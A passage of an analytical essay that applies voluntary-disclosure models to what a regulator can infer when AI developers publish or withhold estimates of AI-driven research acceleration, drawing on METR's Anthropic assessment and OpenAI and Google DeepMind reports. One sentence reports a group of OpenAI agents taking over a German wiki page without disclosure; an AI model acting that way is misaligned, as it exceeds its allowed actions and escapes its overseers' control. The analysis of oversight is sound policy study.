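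Reassuring news has the opposite effect. If the evaluator finds that acceleration is at most 2.0, the cutoff falls to 1.67, and a developer at 1.9 that would have published without the news is now better off silent. The same asymmetry appears in a model by Acharya and colleagues that includes timing. Bad market news triggers immediate disclosures and good market news slows them down, so negative announcements cluster. In a summary of the paper, Acharya says this fits what researchers have observed about earnings warnings, which cluster within an industry and come sooner when market conditions are poor, while good news does not cluster.

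If AI developers behave in the same way, one company's alarming figure could prompt several others to publish within days, assuming that the regulator takes it as a sign of how fast the whole industry is moving. The regulator should be careful about reading such a burst as a sudden industry-wide speed-up, because it might consist of old figures that became worth publishing once the regulator expected worse. The regulator would have more reason to worry about the developers that stayed silent.

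The prospect of outside news also gives developers a reason to wait, since they can publish a figure later but cannot take one back. In Acharya's account, a firm that discloses gives up the chance that public news will leave its share price higher than its own information would. Suppose the developer at 1.9 knows that the evaluator's report is a month away, and cares only about the regulator's estimate after that. If it publishes now, the regulator will estimate its acceleration at 1.9. If it waits, the report will show that its acceleration is at most 2.0, and the regulator will infer 1.67 from its continued silence. So it waits, even though its figure is better than average. In the model, firms may disclose nothing at all before scheduled public news. Silence just before a major outside assessment is therefore weaker evidence of a high figure than silence at other times.

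The news considered so far has been reliable, but rumors and leaks may be false. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) study an outside report that may be accurate or pure noise. The manager decides whether to disclose before seeing the report. In their main version, the report is always noise when the manager has no information, because the firm has nothing to leak.

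Suppose a leak puts a developer's acceleration at 2.3, just below the 2.33 cutoff, and the developer has published nothing. A developer that knew its figure was 2.3 would have published it, so the regulator concludes that the leak is false. Because false leaks are more likely when no internal figure exists, the regulator becomes more confident that the developer has no figure and moves its estimate back toward 2.0. But then a developer that really is at 2.3 should stay silent, because the regulator would disbelieve even an accurate leak.

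In this case, the equilibrium has two cutoffs instead of one. Between them, informed developers only sometimes publish, and they do so less often the higher their figure. Both cutoffs are lower than the one that would apply if the outside report were uninformative, so developers volunteer less than they otherwise would. Frenkel and colleagues do not conclude that the market is less informed overall, since some of the leaks are true. Their result depends on leaks being more accurate when the manager is informed. This seems realistic for an internal measurement of research speed, which an outsider could hardly guess.

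### What changes when developers report every year

A developer that publishes a figure also reveals that it measures research acceleration. *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) models firms that decide each period whether to disclose. In the model, a firm that has information in one period is more likely to have it in the next, and disclosure carries a cost. A firm that discloses implicitly commits to keep doing so, because investors will no longer attribute its silence to a lack of information. Firms that foresee this are less willing to disclose in the first place.

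The effect appears in the acceleration example even without a disclosure cost. Suppose there are two years, and the regulator initially puts the probability p that the developer has a figure at 0.75. A developer has a figure in both years or in neither, and the second year's figure is unrelated to the first. If the developer publishes in the first year, the regulator knows that it measures. Full unraveling then applies in the second year, and the regulator's estimate after silence would be 3.0. If the developer stays silent in the first year, p falls to 0.5, since half of the silent developers have no figure. If it is silent again in the second year, the regulator's estimate rises only to 2.17.

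A developer can hide a bad second-year figure only if it stayed silent in the first year. This matters to a developer near the cutoff, which has little to gain from publishing in the first year anyway. If developers care equally about both years, the first-year cutoff drops from 2.33 to about 2.16, and the share of informed developers that withhold rises from 33% to 42%. Because more of them withhold, first-year silence is slightly more suspicious, and it lowers the regulator's belief that the developer has a figure to about 0.56 instead of 0.5. A developer at 2.25 would have published if the regulator had asked only once, but now stays silent so that it can hide a bad figure next year.

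There is evidence that disclosure commits firms in this way. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* used a quasi-natural experiment to separate the effect of past disclosure from the lasting traits that make some firms disclose more than others. It found that past disclosure explained 70.3% of the correlation over time in managers' decisions to issue forecasts. Unlike acceleration figures, however, forecasts are a routine part of corporate life. The result also concerns firms that continue once they have started, and these are easier to observe than firms that never start for fear of having to continue.

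A longer horizon can also encourage disclosure. Smith notes that real managers often disclose bad news, which the basic model cannot explain, and cites work by Beyer and Dye on managers who do so to build a reputation for being forthcoming. A developer that once published an embarrassing figure has shown that it doesn't only report good ones, so the regulator is more likely to believe it when it later has nothing to report. The two-year example leaves out this effect because it assumes that every informed developer is strategic and that the regulator knows it. In Kremer and colleagues' two-period model, managers disclose most in both periods when they care only about the final one. In the acceleration example, concern for the future instead reduces disclosure, because publishing a figure reveals a lasting habit of measuring.

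The date of a disclosure also carries information. Suppose a developer has published one of two measurements it could have made, and the regulator wonders about the other. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) found in *Not Only What but Also When* that later disclosures get a more favorable interpretation, although a developer that published promptly might seem to have less to hide. This holds even though the time at which a manager learns something has nothing to do with how good the news is.

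The explanation in their 2011 draft also applies to acceleration. Suppose a developer publishes its first result in the second year. If it had held another result in the first year that was low enough to publish then, it would have published it. The regulator can therefore rule out some results that developers would have published in the first year but would hide in the second. All of these are worse than the regulator's average guess about the missing measurement, so ruling them out makes the estimate more favorable to the developer. The effect relies on fairly subtle reasoning by the regulator, and it would be unwise to reward late reporting on this basis, but it weakens the natural suspicion that a late figure is a sign of concealment.

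Long silences are harder to interpret. Suppose again that measuring is a habit, and that developers are too short-sighted to plan for later years. A regulator that starts at p = 0.75 lowers its belief to 0.50 after one silent year, 0.29 after two and 0.16 after three. Its estimate for the silent developer also falls, from 2.33 in the first year to 2.17, 2.09 and 2.04 in the next three. By the fourth year, the regulator believes that the developer probably doesn't measure, so it treats the developer as practically average. An informed developer would value a reputation for not measuring. Frenkel and colleagues describe a two-period model by Grubb (2011) in which senders try to acquire a reputation for seldom having information, because their silence then counts less against them.

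The conclusion reverses if developers become more likely to have a figure over time. Suppose there is one figure to find, and a developer without it has a 50% chance of obtaining it each year. The probability that the developer has the figure is 0.5 in the first year and 0.75 by the second, so the regulator's estimate for a developer that stays silent rises from 2.17 to 2.33. Two years of silence can therefore move the estimate by the same amount in either direction. To tell which way, the regulator needs evidence on whether developers measure their acceleration and when they started.

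## What do developers know about their own acceleration?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind collect data on the pace of their own research, and at least two of them were doing so well before they published much of it. Since January 2025, OpenAI has tracked how many experiments its researchers run. By the time of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic was testing its models on AI research tasks, surveying staff about their use of AI, and monitoring internally for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of how capable its models are.

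If being informed only means having relevant data, p is close to 1 for all three. But a regulator may also want to know whether a developer has used its data to estimate its acceleration, and whether that estimate is any good. The evidence that developers have made estimates, or that their estimates are good, is much weaker. Each of these claims also has different consequences for a developer that says it is silent because it has nothing to publish.

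### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of what a developer knows comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

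The material Anthropic showed METR included benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts of a future model's metrics and "AI speedup analyses", according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic had therefore already tried to work out how much AI was speeding up its research.

METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The method compares how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. METR arrived at a ratio of 1.9, which is what the method would give if the index had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since.

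| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the wide range in the table, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A regulator would have little to worry about if the true figure were 1.1, but at 2.9 Anthropic would be far past a trigger of 2.0.

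METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it is. All of these numbers are for well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and METR was uncertain how well they apply to messier work.

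People outside the company had much less evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend. He reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. So Anthropic's private evidence pointed to a higher figure than well-informed outsiders expected.

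Anthropic knew less about the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If the extra 0.9 is divided in that proportion, AI contributed about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2, so without AI's help the company would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

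Anthropic's employees also disagreed about AI's share of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as its own team how to combine it. A regulator worried about a feedback loop would most like to know AI's share, but even the people with full access to the data could only guess at it.

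Anthropic's published estimates also kept changing. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's late September documentation for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model. METR's 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the data. Each number may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that review midway through the assessment.

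### OpenAI's counts and Google DeepMind's index

OpenAI's September post mostly measures activity. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every day of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures measure inputs, so an agent that runs for eight hours and accomplishes nothing still counts as a full agent-workday.

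Success rates are better evidence of what the agents achieve. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could inflate the success rates if agents do worse at open-ended work, where success is harder to establish.

OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses of its data. Its "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its usage numbers leave out some tools. The company called its measurements preliminary and expected overall progress to speed up less than the counts suggest. It did not say how many times faster research was moving overall, and reported only many staff members' general impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. Some of the most persuasive evidence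 is that researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and that attendance fell at the troubleshooting office hours held by several teams.

In its November post, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that the agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, double the rate in March. Success ranged from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's AI use had reached $2,400 a day, about four times the August level, and the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's post also has a section on the OpenAI ECI, which appears to be a counterpart of the index METR used at Anthropic. OpenAI therefore seems to have what it needs to make a similar estimate of how fast its models are improving.

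Google DeepMind reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its October 2026 safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the research with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. It also reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

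A steady index doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, because it doesn't show how fast the models would have improved without it. Suppose good ideas were getting harder to find, so that progress would have slowed to 0.7 times its old pace, and AI made the research 1.4 times as fast. The pace would then be 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 times the old one, and the index would look steady even though AI was contributing a great deal. The 88% figure is also hard to interpret, because a person who types a one-line instruction and a person who writes half the code could both count as steering or contributing.

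On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark may be consistent with the October report, since AI could have become more useful in the meantime or, as in the example above, kept progress from slowing. Still, if a regulator had asked Google DeepMind in December how much AI was speeding up its research, the lab could have given either answer in good faith.

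### Why self-reports mislead

Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them takes little effort, and Anthropic has done it repeatedly. In informal Slack polls in October, staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. Brinsa reports that the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this result as very loose evidence, and it concerns individual work rather than how fast the models improve.

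The best-known reason to distrust such answers is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The participants listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The size of the slowdown was uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but on average the programmers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. The tools have improved so much since the trial ended in June 2025 that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

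A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning participants took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) judged these estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

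The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts six of them to 9 hours and the other four to 1 hour. With AI, all ten take 58 hours instead of 100, a saving of 42%. If the programmer leaves the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Timing is also a problem, because people who run several agents at once struggle to say how long any one task took.

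These problems would be acute for an AI company that wanted a better estimate of its own acceleration. It would have to take agents away from some of the people who use them most, for long enough to measure the difference, and it would lose more work by doing so as the agents improve.

Surveys avoid that cost, but their results depend heavily on wording. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about how much more value AI let them create were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap arises partly because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, AI has made the task ten times faster without increasing the value of what the researcher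 produces in that hour.

The answers about value may also be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

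Anthropic's surveys have been smaller, with fewer than 20 people each for the documentation of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 in a Slack poll for Mythos. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It advised companies to ask about value rather than speed, use larger samples, and survey managers or people who study productivity.

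Redwood Research has pointed out that, taken literally, a company made four times as productive by AI should be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast. It thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Employees who answer "four times" in a survey have probably not made this comparison.

Developers can't measure their acceleration just by counting output either, as a reader's comment on an article by Kwa helps to show. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work, and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work, or that much of the new code adds little to the research. A company can know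 exactly how much code it writes without knowing which explanation is true.

### The other leading developers

It is unclear whether Meta, SpaceX's AI division, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published comparable figures. A regulator would have to check technical reports, securities filings and interviews, in both Chinese and English, before treating any of them as silent.

There is little direct evidence about whether they measure their acceleration. METR has piloted risk assessments with Meta, Amazon, and the three developers discussed above. METR studies acceleration, but its work with Meta doesn't show that Meta has a figure for its own acceleration.

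The indirect evidence is stronger. An index like the one METR used needs little more than benchmark scores and dates, and companies that train a series of models already test each one. Their software also records code changes and experiments. All five very probably have relevant data. It is much less certain that any of them has used it to estimate acceleration, particularly if a company has only a few comparable models, because one odd score could then change the result.

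The three companies that have published don't tell a regulator how common measurement is, since a company that publishes a measurement must have made one. Dye's model offers a rough way around this problem. In the version where acceleration is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0, the share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (silent share)²

If only three of the eight developers had published (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), the silent share would be 5/8 and p would be 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. The next table shows how much the answer changes if the regulator has overlooked one or two disclosures.

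| Developers that publish, out of eight | Implied p | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 2.45 |

These values of p are crude because they come from only eight companies, and the formula assumes that publishing has no drawbacks of its own and that every developer wants to look slow. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about 2, and OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, so some developers evidently have other motives. If informed developers stay silent for reasons unrelated to their figures, the true p is higher than the formula implies. If fast developers publish because they want to look fast, fewer of the silent ones are hiding anything, and the true p is lower.

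### Data, estimates and reliable estimates

A regulator should hold three claims about a developer with different degrees of confidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has relevant data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Has an estimate of its acceleration | Several | Probably | Yes, of no significant acceleration | Unknown |
| Has a reliable estimate | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely |

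The excuse in Dye's model, that the developer has nothing to disclose, is hardly believable when the regulator asks for data. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure that a developer has dated benchmark scores, and the developer doesn't produce them. In the example with accelerations between 1.0 and 3.0, the regulator would then estimate the developer's acceleration at 2.82. This assumes that the developer loses nothing else by handing over the scores, but raw scores for unreleased models may be more sensitive than a summary.

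The excuse is much stronger when the regulator asks for an estimate. A developer can have years of benchmark scores and truthfully answer that nobody has calculated its acceleration. If the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer has an estimate, silence justifies a reading of only 2.23. How suspicious a company looks therefore depends heavily on what it failed to provide. A developer can also preserve the excuse by telling its analysts not to do the calculation, which is far easier than running a laboratory without collecting any data.

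A developer with several estimates may say that it has no single figure. Anthropic could have said so truthfully in the autumn of 2026, when its estimates ranged from 1.5 to nearly 2. But it was still informed in Dye's sense, because it could have shown the regulator any or all of those estimates.

A developer that doubts its estimate can still disclose it, and the regulator can discount the number. Suppose the regulator starts from an average of 2.0 and moves only halfway toward any figure a developer publishes, because it considers the estimates noisy. A published 1.0 then counts as 1.5, and a published 3.0 counts as 2.5. With p at 0.99, the regulator's estimate after silence is 2.41 instead of 2.82, because even the worst disclosure would have raised it only to 2.5. Noise therefore makes silence less damaging to a developer. But 9% of informed developers still withhold, so a silent developer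 is no more likely to lack an estimate.

These measurements may be getting noisier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of publicly available models, reports that research-relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure even as they improve quickly. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Its models already solve most of the tasks, so scores have little room to rise, and an index built on these benchmarks could level off while research continues to speed up. A developer with a high figure has an interest in calling its measurements too unreliable to publish, and a regulator cannot dismiss that claim when METR's own analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

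## Could a developer have other reasons to speak or stay silent?

Reading silence as a sign of high acceleration assumes that the developer wants to look slow and that publishing would not harm it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. A developer may want investors, customers and recruits to think that its research is speeding up, in which case it would hide low figures. It may also hold back evidence that would help its rivals.

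### Pleasing investors or the regulator

Suppose investors and the regulator see the same published figures and form the same estimate of a developer's acceleration. Investors reward a high estimate and the regulator punishes one. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the developer puts on investors. Its payoff is

w × (investors' estimate) − (1 − w) × (regulator's estimate)

Since the two estimates are equal, the payoff is (2w − 1) times either one. The developer wants to look slow when w is below 1/2, as in the earlier examples, and fast when w is above 1/2, which reverses the unraveling. Among the five developers with accelerations of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the fastest then publish first, and only the one at 1.0 has nothing to gain by publishing. The regulator can infer from its silence that its acceleration is the lowest possible.

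A regulator that knew w could therefore still interpret silence, but regulators usually have to guess a company's priorities. Suppose acceleration is equally likely to take any value between 1.0 and 3.0, every developer has measured its own, and half of them favor investors, whatever their figures. If the regulator assumes that silent developers average 2.0, the developers that favor investors withhold figures below 2.0 and the others withhold figures above it. Half of all developers stay silent. The withheld figures below 2.0 have an average of 1.5 and those above it have an average of 2.5. The two groups are the same size, so the regulator's estimate of 2.0 is correct. The silent developers have the same mix of figures as the whole industry, so silence is uninformative even though p is 1.

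In *Voluntary Disclosure under Uncertainty about the Reporting Objective*, Einhorn (2007) studied disclosure when investors do not know whether a manager wants a high or low share price. Managers usually prefer a high price, but one who is about to buy shares would prefer a low one.

The even split is a special case. Let q be the probability that a developer favors investors, and s the regulator's estimate after silence. Developers hiding low figures pull the correct estimate down, and developers hiding high figures pull it up. The two effects balance when

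q(s − 1)² = (1 − q)(3 − s)²

| q | Estimate after silence | All developers that are silent | Silent developers hiding a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 10% | 91% |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 30% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 2.33 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 40% | 33% |

A 1% chance that a developer wants to look fast lets the others hide their figures about as well as a 1% chance of having no figure did in Dye's model. In both cases, the estimate after silence is 2.82 and a tenth of developers are silent.

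This makes it harder to work out p from the number of silent developers. If half are silent, Dye's model implies that p is 0.75 and that a regulator should read silence as 2.33. The two-audience model fits the same number with p = 1 and q = 0.5, and the regulator should then read silence as 2.0. The published figures can help the regulator choose between the two models. In Dye's model nobody publishes a figure above 2.33, so a developer that volunteers 2.8 must have some reason to want to look fast.

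Publishing also reveals the developer's priorities. Suppose the regulator starts with q = 0.5 and a developer publishes 2.6. Only developers that favor investors publish figures above 2.0, so the regulator learns that this one does. If those priorities don't change and the developer is silent the next year, the regulator can infer that its acceleration has fallen. But priorities can change quickly. A company that has just finished raising money, or that faces a new law, may care more about the regulator than it did the year before, and its silence would then be a bad sign again.

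### Triggers, rivals and nervous developers

Having two audiences can lead a developer to withhold both very good and very bad news, even when everyone knows what it wants. In Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990), good news raises a firm's market price but may provoke an opponent into an action that hurts the firm.

To apply this to acceleration, suppose a developer gains one point for each point of investors' estimate of its acceleration, but loses 1.4 points if the regulator's estimate reaches a trigger of 2.5. In one equilibrium, developers whose acceleration is between 1.91 and 2.5 publish. Those below 1.91 stay silent because publishing would disappoint investors, and those at 2.5 or above stay silent because publishing would make the regulator act. The silent developers are 71% of the total and their average is 1.91, so a regulator that looks only at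 the average would not act, even though about 35% of them are at or above the trigger.

The same developers, with the same payoffs, could also be in a different equilibrium. If both audiences read silence as 1.0, every developer does at least as well by publishing, including those that set off the trigger. Wagenhofer found that his model always has an equilibrium with full disclosure and may also have others with partial disclosure. So even a regulator that knew every developer's motives might be unable to interpret silence unless it also knew how developers expected others to interpret it.

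A developer may also worry about how competitors would respond. In *Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game*, Darrough and Stoughton (1990) modeled an established firm whose good news would please investors but attract a new entrant. They found that the threat of entry can encourage disclosure, because a firm with disappointing news can publish it to deter entrants. Among AI developers, proof that automation had doubled one company's pace would give others a reason to spend more on automating their own research. A developer worried about this would prefer to look slow, as would one that feared the regulator.

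So far we have assumed that the developer knows how its audience will react. Bond and Zeng, in their article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, consider a sender that doesn't know whether its audience wants a high number or a low one. They give investors and regulators as an example. The unraveling stops if the sender is uncertain and also dislikes risk. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop it, because the sender can still work out its average payoff from publishing.

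Suppose a developer thinks that investors and the regulator are equally likely to be the audience that matters, and that it minds a loss twice as much as it enjoys a gain of the same size. If it publishes 3.0 instead of being taken for average (2.0), it is equally likely to gain or lose one point, which is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to it. Publishing 2.2 is worth only −0.1. If silence is worth −0.2, because either audience dislikes not knowing, developers between 1.6 and 2.4 publish and the rest stay silent. The silent developers still average 2.0, although none of them is close to that figure, and 42% of them are above 2.5, compared with 25% of all developers. Bond and Zeng cite research on business schools that partly fits this pattern, with top schools the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely.

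A developer may also be unsure how its figure compares with everyone else's. *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001) models two firms that compete for one investor's money. Each firm knows its own return but not whether it is high or low for the industry. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, but it depends on the investor committing in advance to assume the worst about a silent firm. Otherwise, when one firm reveals a poor return, the investor prefers to gamble on the other.

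A regulator with a small staff could have the same problem. Suppose it can inspect only one of two developers, and one has published 2.6 while the other has said nothing. If the regulator's actual estimate for the silent developer is 2.0, it will inspect the one that published. Developers that foresee this have a good reason not to publish, even if the regulator has said it will treat silence with suspicion.

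### Why have developers volunteered high figures?

On the first Sunday of September 2026, OpenAI published its post on how heavily its researchers use AI agents, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the safety frameworks that companies now adopt by choice.

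Anthropic behaved similarly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR to assess it while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of model improvement. Anthropic then allowed METR to publish an estimate of about twice the earlier pace.

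A company that mainly wanted to look slow to a regulator would not have made these disclosures. Marketing is one explanation. OpenAI sells agents, and its own researchers' heavy use of them is good advertising. The post appeared days after the company began rolling out a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had prospective shareholders to consider, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company's securities filing said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Publishing a high figure may also be fairly safe in the United States. As Chan and Huamani point out, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, so a developer has less to fear from a regulator's estimate.

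Marketing explains the headline numbers better than it explains the warnings and caveats that came with them. OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. That warning could still serve as marketing, because it can make a product sound powerful, but OpenAI also admitted to weaknesses in its data, which is poor advertising.

The companies may also want to change policy, in which case a developer benefits when the regulator's estimate of acceleration is higher. A developer that wants a law binding the whole industry needs lawmakers to believe that acceleration is real, and its own data are among the best evidence available. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a law also hurts a developer less than safeguards imposed on it alone, and could help it if its rivals found compliance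 harder. Disclosing a high figure would help this developer with both audiences, so silence would suggest that its acceleration is low.

A company might also publish because it thinks the public should know, whatever the figure is. OpenAI published its low success rate on some kinds of task along with the high ones, which supports this explanation. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been equally open about everything a regulator would want to know. Kahn reports that in the days before the September post, evidence emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Anthropic dropped METR's check of how Anthropic divides its computing power.

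Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives a more hostile explanation. Amodei had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Presenting it as a real check therefore looks to Gyges like an attempt to evade oversight. On this view, a company gives access to an evaluator it has chosen to avoid having a stricter one imposed. The cancelled check on computing power supports the point about authority. But METR also published a finding that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, which counts against the claim that the aim was to keep regulators away.

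The record so far doesn't show whether developers publish for marketing or policy reasons, because both lead them to publish high figures. It would become more informative if progress slowed, because a company publishing for marketing would probably drop the measure or switch to a better-looking one, while a candid company would report the disappointing number in the same form as before. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem very afraid of publishing high headline figures, so if either declined to publish its next one, a regulator would have only weak grounds for assuming that the figure was high.

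### When publishing is costly

In Verrecchia's model (*Discretionary Disclosure*, 1983), a manager may also stay silent because publishing is itself costly, even though the market knows that the manager is informed and wants a high price. The most common example of such a cost is that competitors can use the information.

The cost is easy to add to the acceleration example. Suppose every developer is informed and wants to look slow. Let c now stand for the disclosure cost, in the same units as acceleration, and t for the cutoff. A developer at the cutoff that publishes gets an estimate of t and pays c. If it stays silent, the regulator assumes the average of the silent group, which is halfway between t and 3. The developer is indifferent when

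t + c = (t + 3)/2

which gives t = 3 − 2c. The estimate after silence is 3 − c.

| Disclosure cost | Cutoff | Estimate after silence | Developers that are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 2.90 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 100% |

If publishing costs 0.5, a developer at 2.1 stays silent and lets the regulator estimate 2.5, because correcting the overestimate is worth less than 0.5. This could not happen in Dye's model, where an informed developer always publishes if the regulator would otherwise overestimate it.

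The table also shows why "it would help our rivals" is an incomplete defense of silence. With a cost of 0.5, every silent developer can truthfully say that publishing would hurt it, but every silent developer also has a figure of 2.0 or above, because those with lower figures published despite the cost. A regulator can therefore accept the excuse and still conclude that the figure is probably high. Silence becomes uninformative only when the cost is large enough to stop even the slowest developer from publishing.

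Even a small publishing cost can keep a developer quiet if it is torn between its audiences. Suppose publishing costs 0.1 and w is 0.4. The developer still wants to look slow, but each point of acceleration changes its payoff by only 0.2, so the 0.1 cost has the same effect as a cost of 0.5 would have on a developer that cares only about the regulator. Its cutoff is therefore 2.0, compared with 2.8 for a regulator-only developer that also faces a cost of 0.1.

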